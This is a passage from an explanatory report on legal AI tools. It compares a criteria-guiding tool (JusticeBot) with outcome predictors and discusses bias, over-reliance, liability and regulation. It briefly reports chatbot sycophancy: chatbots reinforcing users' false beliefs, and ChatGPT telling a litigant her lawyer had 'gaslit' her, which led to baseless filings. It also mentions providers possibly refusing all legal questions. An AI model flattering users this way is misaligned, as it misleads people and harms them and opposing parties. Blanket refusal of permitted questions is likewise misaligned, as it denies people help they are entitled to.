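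*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. This directly affects JusticeBot, which relies on users to compare their own situations with past cases. After reading the same summaries, Roy could decide that Côté is like the tenant whose seven late payments counted as frequent, while Côté could decide that he is like the tenant whose two late payments did not.

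Legal knowledge doesn't seem to protect people from favoring their own side. Spamann had law students argue an insider trading case in class, with randomly assigned roles. Most had only 15 to 30 minutes to read the material and 10 minutes to argue. Over 50% of those representing the party bringing the appeal predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those representing the other side. Because the roles were random, the difference shows bias even though nobody knows the correct prediction, but it doesn't show which side was further from the truth.

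Practising lawyers also misjudge their own cases. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 US lawyers, each with a case expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, how likely they were to achieve their minimum goal. The average answer was 64%, and 57% succeeded. The errors were larger among the most and least confident lawyers. UCI News reported that those who put their chances at 86 to 100% succeeded only 70% of the time. The 65 who put theirs at 45% or less gave an average of 27%, but 48% of them succeeded. Lawyers with more than ten years of experience predicted no more accurately than the rest.

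These figures are an imperfect test of forecasting court decisions, because the lawyers chose their own goals and 59% of the cases settled. Still, they suggest that Roy couldn't avoid the problem by asking a lawyer, though a lawyer would be less likely to misunderstand the criteria.

An outcome predictor has the advantage of having no stake in Roy's dispute, but her bias can enter through the facts if she describes the dispute herself. She might write that Côté is "constantly late" and leave out that she accepted rent on the tenth for years. Some people also want a chatbot to agree with them. In *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a study by the British law reform organisation JUSTICE, one person described a possible medical negligence claim and asked the chatbot whether it agreed with their assessment. JUSTICE warns that chatbots trained to be friendly may reinforce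 false beliefs.

### Whether a tool can correct the bias

Warning people about the bias doesn't help much. In an earlier experiment, Babcock and colleagues found that litigants who knew about it expected the other side to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. Spamann reminded some of the students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect.

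Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better in the motorcycle experiment. In the 23 pairs that did so, the gap between the two sides' guesses fell to $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle. But when Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 212 of the lawyers in their study to give reasons why they might fail before estimating their chances, their average confidence was 64%, the same as that of the other lawyers. The lawyers' opinions may have been harder to change because they were already working on real cases for clients, while the students had only just received their roles.

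JusticeBot already shows users cases that went each way, so Roy has to look at some landlords who failed to prove serious prejudice. This may work a little like listing the weaknesses in her own case. A stronger version would have her write down Côté's best argument before she answers each question. Neither measure has been tested with JusticeBot's users.

### Ignoring a prediction or trusting it too much

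Users of a predictor can err by rejecting a correct prediction (under-reliance) or accepting a wrong one (over-reliance). *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. If a predictor is wrong in 20 cases and users follow it in 12 of them, over-reliance is 60%.

The nearest field evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). A judge there decided whether people who had been arrested could go free without paying or had to post cash bail. In a random half of about 1,900 hearings, the judge received a recommendation and scores for the risk that the person would miss court or commit a new crime.

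The judge's decisions differed from the software's recommendations in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen them and in 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendations didn't make the decisions more accurate, and always following them would have made the decisions worse, because the software called for cash bail too often. Ignoring it was therefore often the right choice. Across other studies, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also found that users often overrode such tools and that the tools had at most modest effects on decisions.

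These scores predict what a defendant will do rather than what a court will decide, and an experienced judge knows far more than Roy does and can use that knowledge to question a prediction. Laypeople may be more easily persuaded. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), participants who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers' advice. The model's advice was shorter but used more complex language, which participants may have mistaken for quality. The experiment measured what people said they would do, and their willingness wasn't over-reliance if the advice was good.

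People who use a chatbot for help with a legal dispute usually consult other sources too. JUSTICE surveyed 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute, of whom 233 had used a chatbot for help. Only 6% of the chatbot users used nothing else, and on average they consulted 3.7 sources, so another source may correct a chatbot's mistake. But they were less likely than other respondents to have asked a solicitor (34% against 45%), and JUSTICE hasn't yet studied the quality of the chatbots' answers or whether people acted on them.

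### An experiment that combines the two designs

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool that goes through legal requirements one by one, like a criteria-guiding tool, but also recommends an answer to each. They built it for the Superior Court of Los Angeles, which handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases. In a default judgment, the creditor wins because the debtor never responded. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, such as whether the debt is too old to collect.

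Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes, then reviewed 12 cases each using a checklist of seven requirements. A randomly chosen group also saw the tool's recommendations, with quotes from the case files. Averaged across the requirements, these students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others, and they worked 26% faster. On the requirement about the date of the last payment and the age of the debt, accuracy was 88% with the recommendations and 78% without them.

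Small gains on each requirement can add up. If mistakes were independent, a student would get all seven requirements right in about 42% of cases without the tool and about 63% with it.

The students caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. On six of the seven requirements, students with the tool were one to three percentage points more accurate than the tool alone. This suggests that they didn't simply copy its answers, though the difference could be due to chance.

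The checklist may have helped too. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had a defect that should have prevented a judgment. In the experiment, even the unaided students rejected 8 of the 11 cases they saw with such defects. But they had up to ten minutes per case, so the comparison doesn't isolate the checklist's effect.

Unlike the students, Roy has no legal training. Her question is also different, because no quote from her bank records can prove that five late payments are "frequent". The students mostly had to find facts in about 55 pages of documents, and checking that kind of answer takes less time than finding it.

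Some evidence also suggests that using AI doesn't have to weaken a person's own judgment. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a trial with about 100 law students in which one group used AI at key stages of a legal task. Students who used AI early did better later, even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*

### When a forecast makes someone drop a winning claim

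Suppose that a predictor tells 100 tenants that their claims are 90% likely to fail. Each claim is worth $4,000. If the predictor is well calibrated, ten of the tenants would have won. Whether they should all give up depends on what it costs to go to court:

| Cost of going to court | Ten winners lose by dropping out | Ninety losers save | Overall effect of dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $35,000 | $45,000 | $10,000 saved |
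| $100 | $39,000 | $9,000 | $30,000 lost |

If a tenant stands to win $4,000, she needs a 12.5% chance of winning to justify spending $500 on the claim, but only a 2.5% chance to justify spending $100. A forecast of "90% likely to fail" should therefore lead her to drop the claim if it costs $500 and pursue it if it costs $100. But she may take the forecast to mean that she has no case, and drop the claim even at $100.

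Even at $500, some of the ten winners may have had good reason to continue. One of them might have an email in which the landlord admits responsibility, evidence that the predictor's questions didn't cover. If she trusts the forecast more than the email, she gives up $3,500.

If the predictor wrongly discourages a tenant from suing, nobody will discover the mistake, because no court will decide her claim and there will be no outcome to compare with the forecast. If it wrongly encourages her to sue, she finds out when she loses, and its designers can record the error. Errors from low forecasts can be large. In the lawyers' study, lawyers who gave low estimates put their chance of success at 27% on average but succeeded almost half of the time.

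A discouraging forecast can also make itself come true. Only 6% of defendants in the Los Angeles debt collection cases respond to the claim. A program trained on the resulting default judgments could be right almost every time by predicting that the creditor wins, even when the debt is too old to collect. If a debtor with a good defence sees that forecast and decides not to respond, she will probably lose, and the designers will count the forecast as correct.

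Some mistakes can't be undone. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* mentions immigrants who relied on unverified advice from people who weren't lawyers and missed the deadline to apply for legal residency. Someone who gives up because of a forecast could also miss a deadline.

Guiding tools can cause the same harm. In the example with two criteria, 36% of landlords with a valid claim were wrongly told that they couldn't end the lease, which is even more discouraging than being told they have a 10% chance. But a landlord can go back and see that the result depended on her answering "no" on serious prejudice, and she may then ask a lawyer about that point.

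### Which errors a user can notice

Roy has a good chance of noticing that she is on the wrong route, because the questions won't fit her problem. She can also notice a missing fact if the tool shows what it considered. It is harder for her to tell whether she has misread a criterion, because she would check her answer using the same misunderstanding. She is even less likely to notice her own bias, and outdated content looks like current content unless the tool shows when an expert last checked it.

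If a predictor gives only a result, the user can't see whether it left out an important fact, learned from outdated cases or gave weight to something irrelevant. Its stated confidence may not reveal these errors either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) found that AI systems often gave wrong legal verdicts while rating their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10.

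Sources give users something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model. When the model cited sources, they relied less on its wrong answers and more on its correct ones. But this only works if people open the sources. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how much they check AI answers. Those who had come across invented citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The students may have learned from experience, or careful students may find more invented citations. Someone with a single legal dispute has little chance to learn this way.

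No published study seems to have compared the two designs directly. The Los Angeles experiment comes closest, but both of its groups had a checklist, and neither received a forecast of the court's decision. Research on measuring reliance on legal AI is also new. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that under professional rules, lawyers are supposed to assess how reliable their AI tools are, but the methods for doing so don't exist yet.

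Researchers could compare the two designs directly by randomly giving people with pending disputes a predictor, a guiding tool or neither, recording what they expect on each criterion and overall, and checking those expectations against the eventual decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues that such tests should measure how well people decide and whether they recover from the AI's errors, as well as how confident they feel. It also found that the best kind of support depends on the task, so the better design might differ between criteria such as frequent lateness and serious prejudice.

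Researchers could also count how often people turn down a settlement offer that is at least as good as what the court later awards. Kiser and colleagues used this measure for real lawsuits. This count would still miss everyone who settled or gave up, so the researchers would have to follow those people too and have independent lawyers assess the claims they dropped.

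## Who is responsible for the assessment and its consequences

Suppose JusticeBot leads Anne Roy to conclude that she can end Marc Côté's lease, and the tribunal then rejects her claim. If she answered "yes" to the question about serious prejudice and the tribunal disagreed, the mistaken assessment was hers. If the tool's builders had left out that question, she could have answered everything correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion, and the mistake would be theirs. Anyone who compares her answers with the decision can tell which happened.

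An outcome predictor's mistakes are harder to trace. If it gave Roy an 82% chance of winning and she loses, its designers can point out that one defeat doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because it left an 18% chance of losing. Roy bears the loss in all of these cases. Whether she can hold anyone else responsible depends on what the law counts as legal advice, who gave it, and what they promised.

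### Legal information and legal advice

JusticeBot's builders left the assessment to the user partly for legal reasons. Many jurisdictions allow only lawyers to give legal advice, to protect the public from unqualified advisers. In Quebec, section 128 of the Act respecting the Barreau du Québec (the provincial bar) gives practising lawyers the exclusive right "to give legal advice and consultations on legal matters" for others. It also reserves to them the drafting of documents for use in court. According to Westermann, the Barreau counts any opinion on a legal question as advice if people could disagree about the answer.

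Whether five late payments are "frequent" is a question of that kind. A Quebec lawyer may tell Roy that they are, but a company might be breaking the law if its program told her the same. JusticeBot instead asks her whether they are frequent. Its opening screen explains that it doesn't provide legal advice, and she has to click "I understand" to continue.

Many US states draw the line between legal information and legal advice differently. Westermann cites research by Cabral and colleagues, who found that it usually depends on how specific the information is. A book on how to end a lease is information, while applying the law to one person's facts is advice. JusticeBot seems more likely to count as giving advice under this test, because Westermann wanted its information to be specific to the user's situation. Its statement, based on Roy's answers, that she may be able to end the lease is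 more specific than anything in such a book.

Some US courts have found that even software for filling in forms goes beyond the legal information that non-lawyers may provide. LegalZoom, a commercial service, asked customers questions and used the answers to complete legal forms. The courts seem to have objected that the software selected the right form and placed each answer where it belonged. Texas was more permissive. After the state bar challenged the legal publisher Nolo Press, the legislature allowed books and websites to provide legal information if they state clearly that they don't replace a lawyer's advice.

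In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only certain activities for authorised people, including conducting litigation and speaking for someone in court. Anyone may give general legal advice. An English version of JusticeBot could therefore tell Roy that five late payments are probably "frequent" without breaking these rules, but its provider could still be liable for careless advice.

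### A real difference or only a disclaimer

One way to test whether the user makes the assessment is to ignore the disclaimer and look at what the tool does. Without the disclaimer on its opening screen, JusticeBot would still need Roy to decide whether Côté was frequently late. If a chatbot writes, "This is not legal advice, but five late payments would count as frequent," it has made the assessment itself, despite the disclaimer.

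| What the tool does | Who assesses whether Côté was "frequently late" | Is "not legal advice" an accurate description? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows past cases on both sides and asks Roy | Roy | Mostly |
| Suggests "yes" and asks Roy to confirm | The tool, then Roy | Doubtful, because the suggestion is an opinion |
| Tells Roy that the tribunal will probably agree with her | The tool | No |
| Gives Roy an 82% chance of ending the lease | The tool, without a separate answer | No, if Roy uses it to decide what to do |

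The last column uses the Barreau's broad idea of advice, and a court could take a narrower view. The first row does differ from the others, but the difference is limited because JusticeBot's experts choose the cases that Roy reads. If every example of frequent lateness involved seven or more late payments, she might well decide that five were too few, and the experts would have largely determined her answer. To really leave the assessment to her, they have to choose fair examples and explain them in terms she understands.

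Calling something information also doesn't remove the duty to get it right. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about $800 because its chatbot had misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal held it responsible for the whole website and saw no reason for the passenger to check one part against another. The case was about the airline's own fares, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but a tenant could make the same claim as the passenger if a tool gave her an outdated rule on rent increases.

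Quebec law also limits disclaimers. Under article 1474 of the Civil Code, nobody can exclude liability for financial harm they cause intentionally or through gross fault. A disclaimer might protect JusticeBot's builders if they made an ordinary mistake in a case summary, but it would be much less likely to protect them if they knowingly left a repealed rule online for years.

### What courts expect of people without a lawyer

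People who represent themselves may use software, but courts generally treat whatever they file as their own work. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two recent studies that detected AI writing in over 18% of filings by self-represented litigants in the United States. The share has risen every year since ChatGPT came out.

Some of these filings cite cases that don't exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that a database kept by researcher Damien Charlotin contains more than 2,000 court decisions involving material that AI had made up. Most concern people without a lawyer, but more than 800 concern licensed lawyers. The database can't show how often AI invents cases, because it includes only the errors that a court noticed and wrote about.

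In *Specter Aviation c. Laprade* (2025), Quebec's Superior Court ordered a 74-year-old man who was representing himself to pay $5,000 for citing decisions that AI had invented. He apologized and said he couldn't have defended himself without AI, but the judge still held him responsible for what he had filed. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known American case of this kind, two lawyers and their firm had to pay US$5,000.

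*California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that Robert Buckland, a former UK lord chancellor, wants judges to make people without lawyers pay the other side's costs more often, to limit what he calls "AI slop" litigation. The proposal has some justification, since Côté would have to answer any baseless claim that Roy filed, and Côté may have no lawyer either. But the threat of a costs order can only prevent mistakes that people can recognize.

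Some mistakes are much harder to catch than others. As Hicks explains, anyone can use a free online tool to check whether an American case exists. Checking whether it supports the argument takes careful reading, and checking whether a later court has overturned it usually requires a paid service. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice that a point conceded in a well-written argument is one the client could have won.

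JusticeBot protects its users from invented citations, because experts choose its cases from real decisions. If Roy misjudges whether there was serious prejudice, she hasn't misled the tribunal and has no reason to expect a penalty. But she loses the case, after putting time into a claim she might not have brought with better advice and perhaps ruining her working relationship with Côté.

### What changes when a lawyer uses the tool

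A lawyer who relies on the same software remains responsible for the result. From January 1, 2027, California's SB 574 will forbid lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI, although they may still use it for help. They will have to take reasonable steps to check its output and correct its errors. They will also have to personally verify every citation they file. Carolino quotes the law firm Holland & Knight, which points out that this includes citations from a colleague or an earlier brief.

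The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work and on communicating with clients about it. A New York City Bar committee concluded that AI tools "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

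These duties are easier to apply to citations than to forecasts. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a few minutes, but no source can confirm a 70% chance of winning. The lawyer can still ask how the designers tested the predictor, check which facts it left out, and compare the forecast with an independent view of the case. Passing the number on to Roy without doing any of this would be hard to reconcile with the duty to exercise professional judgment.

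Getting the forecast through a lawyer might not make it more accurate, since lawyers misjudge their own cases too. But Roy would be in a better position if the forecast was wrong. She could complain to the Barreau or sue for negligence, and Quebec lawyers in private practice carry liability insurance. To win a negligence suit, she would have to show that the lawyer had been careless, not just that she had lost her case. If she had used the predictor directly, she would have no professional body to complain to, and the terms of use would probably include a warning not to rely on the forecast.

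### What providers have to answer for

DoNotPay, an American subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" drafted documents and gave advice as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

DoNotPay settled with the FTC, which approved the final order in January 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. According to the FTC's case summary, the notice had to warn them about the limits of the legal features. DoNotPay may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence to support the claim.

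The order concerns advertising, so it doesn't establish who should compensate a customer who lost a case because of bad advice. It could still matter for tools that predict outcomes, because a company might advertise 98% accuracy after testing its program on facts that judges wrote up when they already knew the outcome. That test wouldn't show that the program can forecast new cases, and a regulator could ask the company for evidence that it can.

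A more direct test of liability is under way in Illinois, where the insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Kalish describes Nippon's version of events. In 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for disability benefits. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer reminded her that she had signed away that right. She gave ChatGPT the correspondence and asked whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her. The chatbot replied that he had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to file a motion to reopen the case. Nippon alleges that she then made more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, including one with an invented citation.

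Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists the insurer Nippon's three claims against OpenAI: interfering with the settlement, abuse of the court process and practising law without a licence. Illinois has two laws on unlicensed practice. One, from the 19th century, forbids people without a licence to practise, and the other, from 1917, stops corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious fit, but Nippon relied on the older one. Nippon could therefore lose on this point without the court deciding whether the 1917 law applies to chatbots.

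OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and doesn't use legal knowledge or skill, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The company also pointed out that users agree not to treat the answers as a substitute for professional advice. Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and in OpenAI's view her arguments were her own responsibility.

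Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's contribution to access to justice while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are less contradictory than that suggests, because a legal textbook can also be very useful without intending anything. But a textbook doesn't read a client's correspondence and tell her that her lawyer has misled her. In its reply, Nippon also avoids the question of ChatGPT's intent by arguing that OpenAI is responsible for the tool it made. The case was still pending in October 2026.

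Even if Nippon wins, people who receive bad advice may not benefit much. Nippon, the plaintiff, is Dela Torre's opponent and wants compensation for having to deal with her filings. Dela Torre lost her lawyers and possibly a lot of time, and the lawsuit would not compensate her.

A bill in New York, S7263, would make chatbot providers liable for damage caused by chatbots that impersonate certain licensed professionals. According to JD Supra's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, providers would have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, but this notice would not free the providers from liability. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill covers far more than impersonation and leaves courts to guess where lawful information ends. A cautious provider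 might therefore refuse to answer any legal questions. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists the bill as pending in the Senate Rules Committee, which received it on June 5, 2026.

In May 2025 England's solicitors' regulator, the SRA, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must have insurance. The system takes each step only with the client's approval and can't propose case law, where the risk of invented material is high. The firm's co-founder Philip Young describes the system in the International Bar Association's *Future of law* as a hybrid of a language model and an expert system with fixed rules.

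Garfield had its first trial win in May 2026. Robbie (2026) reports in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* that it helped a freelance consultant recover an unpaid invoice of nearly £7,000. The software prepared the court documents and witness statements for about £400, and a human barrister argued the case. Robbie writes that no lawyer oversaw the work before the trial. If so, the solicitors were responsible for documents they hadn't reviewed individually. One successful claim doesn't show how well this arrangement works, but the consultant knew whom to hold responsible if it failed.

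### Judges and the law on prediction

Judges can't hand their responsibility to a tool, because they have to decide the case themselves and explain why. In France, article 455 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires judgments to state reasons. As Bex and Prakken argue, a forecast that most judges would end Côté's lease is not a legal reason for ending it. Valvoda and colleagues write that lawyers owe their main duty to their clients, while judges owe theirs to the public, which has to be able to understand and criticize their decisions.

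California's new law applies the same principle to arbitrators, who decide disputes privately. They may not delegate any part of their decision to generative AI, and they must tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record.

France also restricts predictions about judges. Since 2019, article L111-13 of its Code of Judicial Organisation has prohibited anyone from reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting how they work. A parallel provision covers the administrative courts. Offenders risk up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. France's Constitutional Council upheld the rule, accepting that profiles of individual judges could lead litigants to choose courts strategically and so disrupt the justice system.

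The ban still allows French companies to predict outcomes, such as custody decisions, from the facts of a case, but they may not use the judge's name to improve the forecast. How much this reduces accuracy depends on the area of law. The loss may be small in ordinary civil cases, where the records of individual judges added little to American forecasts, and larger in custody cases, where Zambrano found large differences between judges. The ban also makes it harder for the public to find out that the result of a case depends on who hears it. Parents might reasonably want to know this, even if they can't choose their judge.

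The European Union regulates some of the tools that judges use. Annex III of its AI Act (2024) classifies an AI system as high-risk if a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, is meant to use it to help research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Systems meant for similar use in alternative dispute resolution are also high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the systems work, test their accuracy and make human oversight possible.

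Roy's use of a predictor would fall outside the Act's high-risk category, as would a law firm's. The same predictor could become high-risk if its provider sold it to a court to help judges decide cases. The Act therefore gives the most protection where a trained judge considers the forecast before deciding, while this category gives none to a layperson who drops a valid claim because of a forecast.

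Article 6 of the Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only perform a preparatory task. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, list indexing, searching and translating documents as examples. A program that finds past decisions on late rent for a judge could qualify. A program that classifies Côté as probably "frequently late" would be much harder to describe as preparatory, because the judge has to decide that very question. The exception never applies to systems that profile people, so it could not cover a tool that used Côté's personal history to estimate whether he would pay on time in future.

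The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, through a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. European courts that use such tools before then still have to follow their own rules on procedure and data protection.

### Whether it is fair to leave the judgment to the user

The first argument for leaving the assessment to Roy is that it respects her choices. She knows how much the late payments bother her and whether she could stand a dispute with Côté. A tool that shows her the criteria and past cases lets her decide for herself without giving an uncertain forecast more authority than it deserves.

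However, this argument combines the question of what the tribunal will probably find with the question of what Roy should do about it, which is for her to decide. A good lawyer would tell her whether the borrowing is likely to count as serious prejudice, then leave her to choose between filing a claim and talking to Côté. She would still make the decision herself, so respect for her autonomy is a weak reason to withhold an assessment she has asked for. The risk of false authority is a better reason, provided the tool can't give a reliable assessment.

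Leaving the assessment to users also puts the most work on the people least prepared for it. Westermann and Benyekhlef acknowledge that using JusticeBot takes relatively high effort, since users have to read cases and compare them with their own. A property manager with 200 flats who uses this free tool may hardly need its case summaries, while a tenant with little education may have to work everything out from them on a phone, and may lose her home if she gets it wrong.

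Defenders of JusticeBot can reply that most of its users aren't choosing between the tool and a lawyer. The vast majority of Americans with low or middle incomes can't get affordable legal help when they need it, according to *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, a guide from IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver. Someone in that position benefits from learning that article 1971 exists and what it requires, even if the hardest question remains. She may also need less help from a lawyer. Roy could pay for an hour's advice on serious prejudice alone, instead of hiring someone to take on the whole case.

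By 2026, though, Roy can also ask a chatbot, which will usually give her a view for free. If the rules on legal practice lead careful designers to leave the contested question unanswered, while general chatbots answer it with a disclaimer, the rules push people towards the tools with the least legal supervision. IAALS calls these rules vague and unevenly enforced. It suggests that regulators publish policies on when they won't prosecute providers of legal tools, so responsible designers know what their tools may do.

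Such a policy would let more tools give people a view of their case, but someone would still have to be responsible for that view. At Garfield, named solicitors are responsible for the AI system's work and insurance covers it, while the client still approves each step. A similar firm for landlords and tenants could tell Roy whether her borrowing is likely to count as serious prejudice and let her decide whether to file. If it advised her carelessly, she could claim against the firm, which would be insured.
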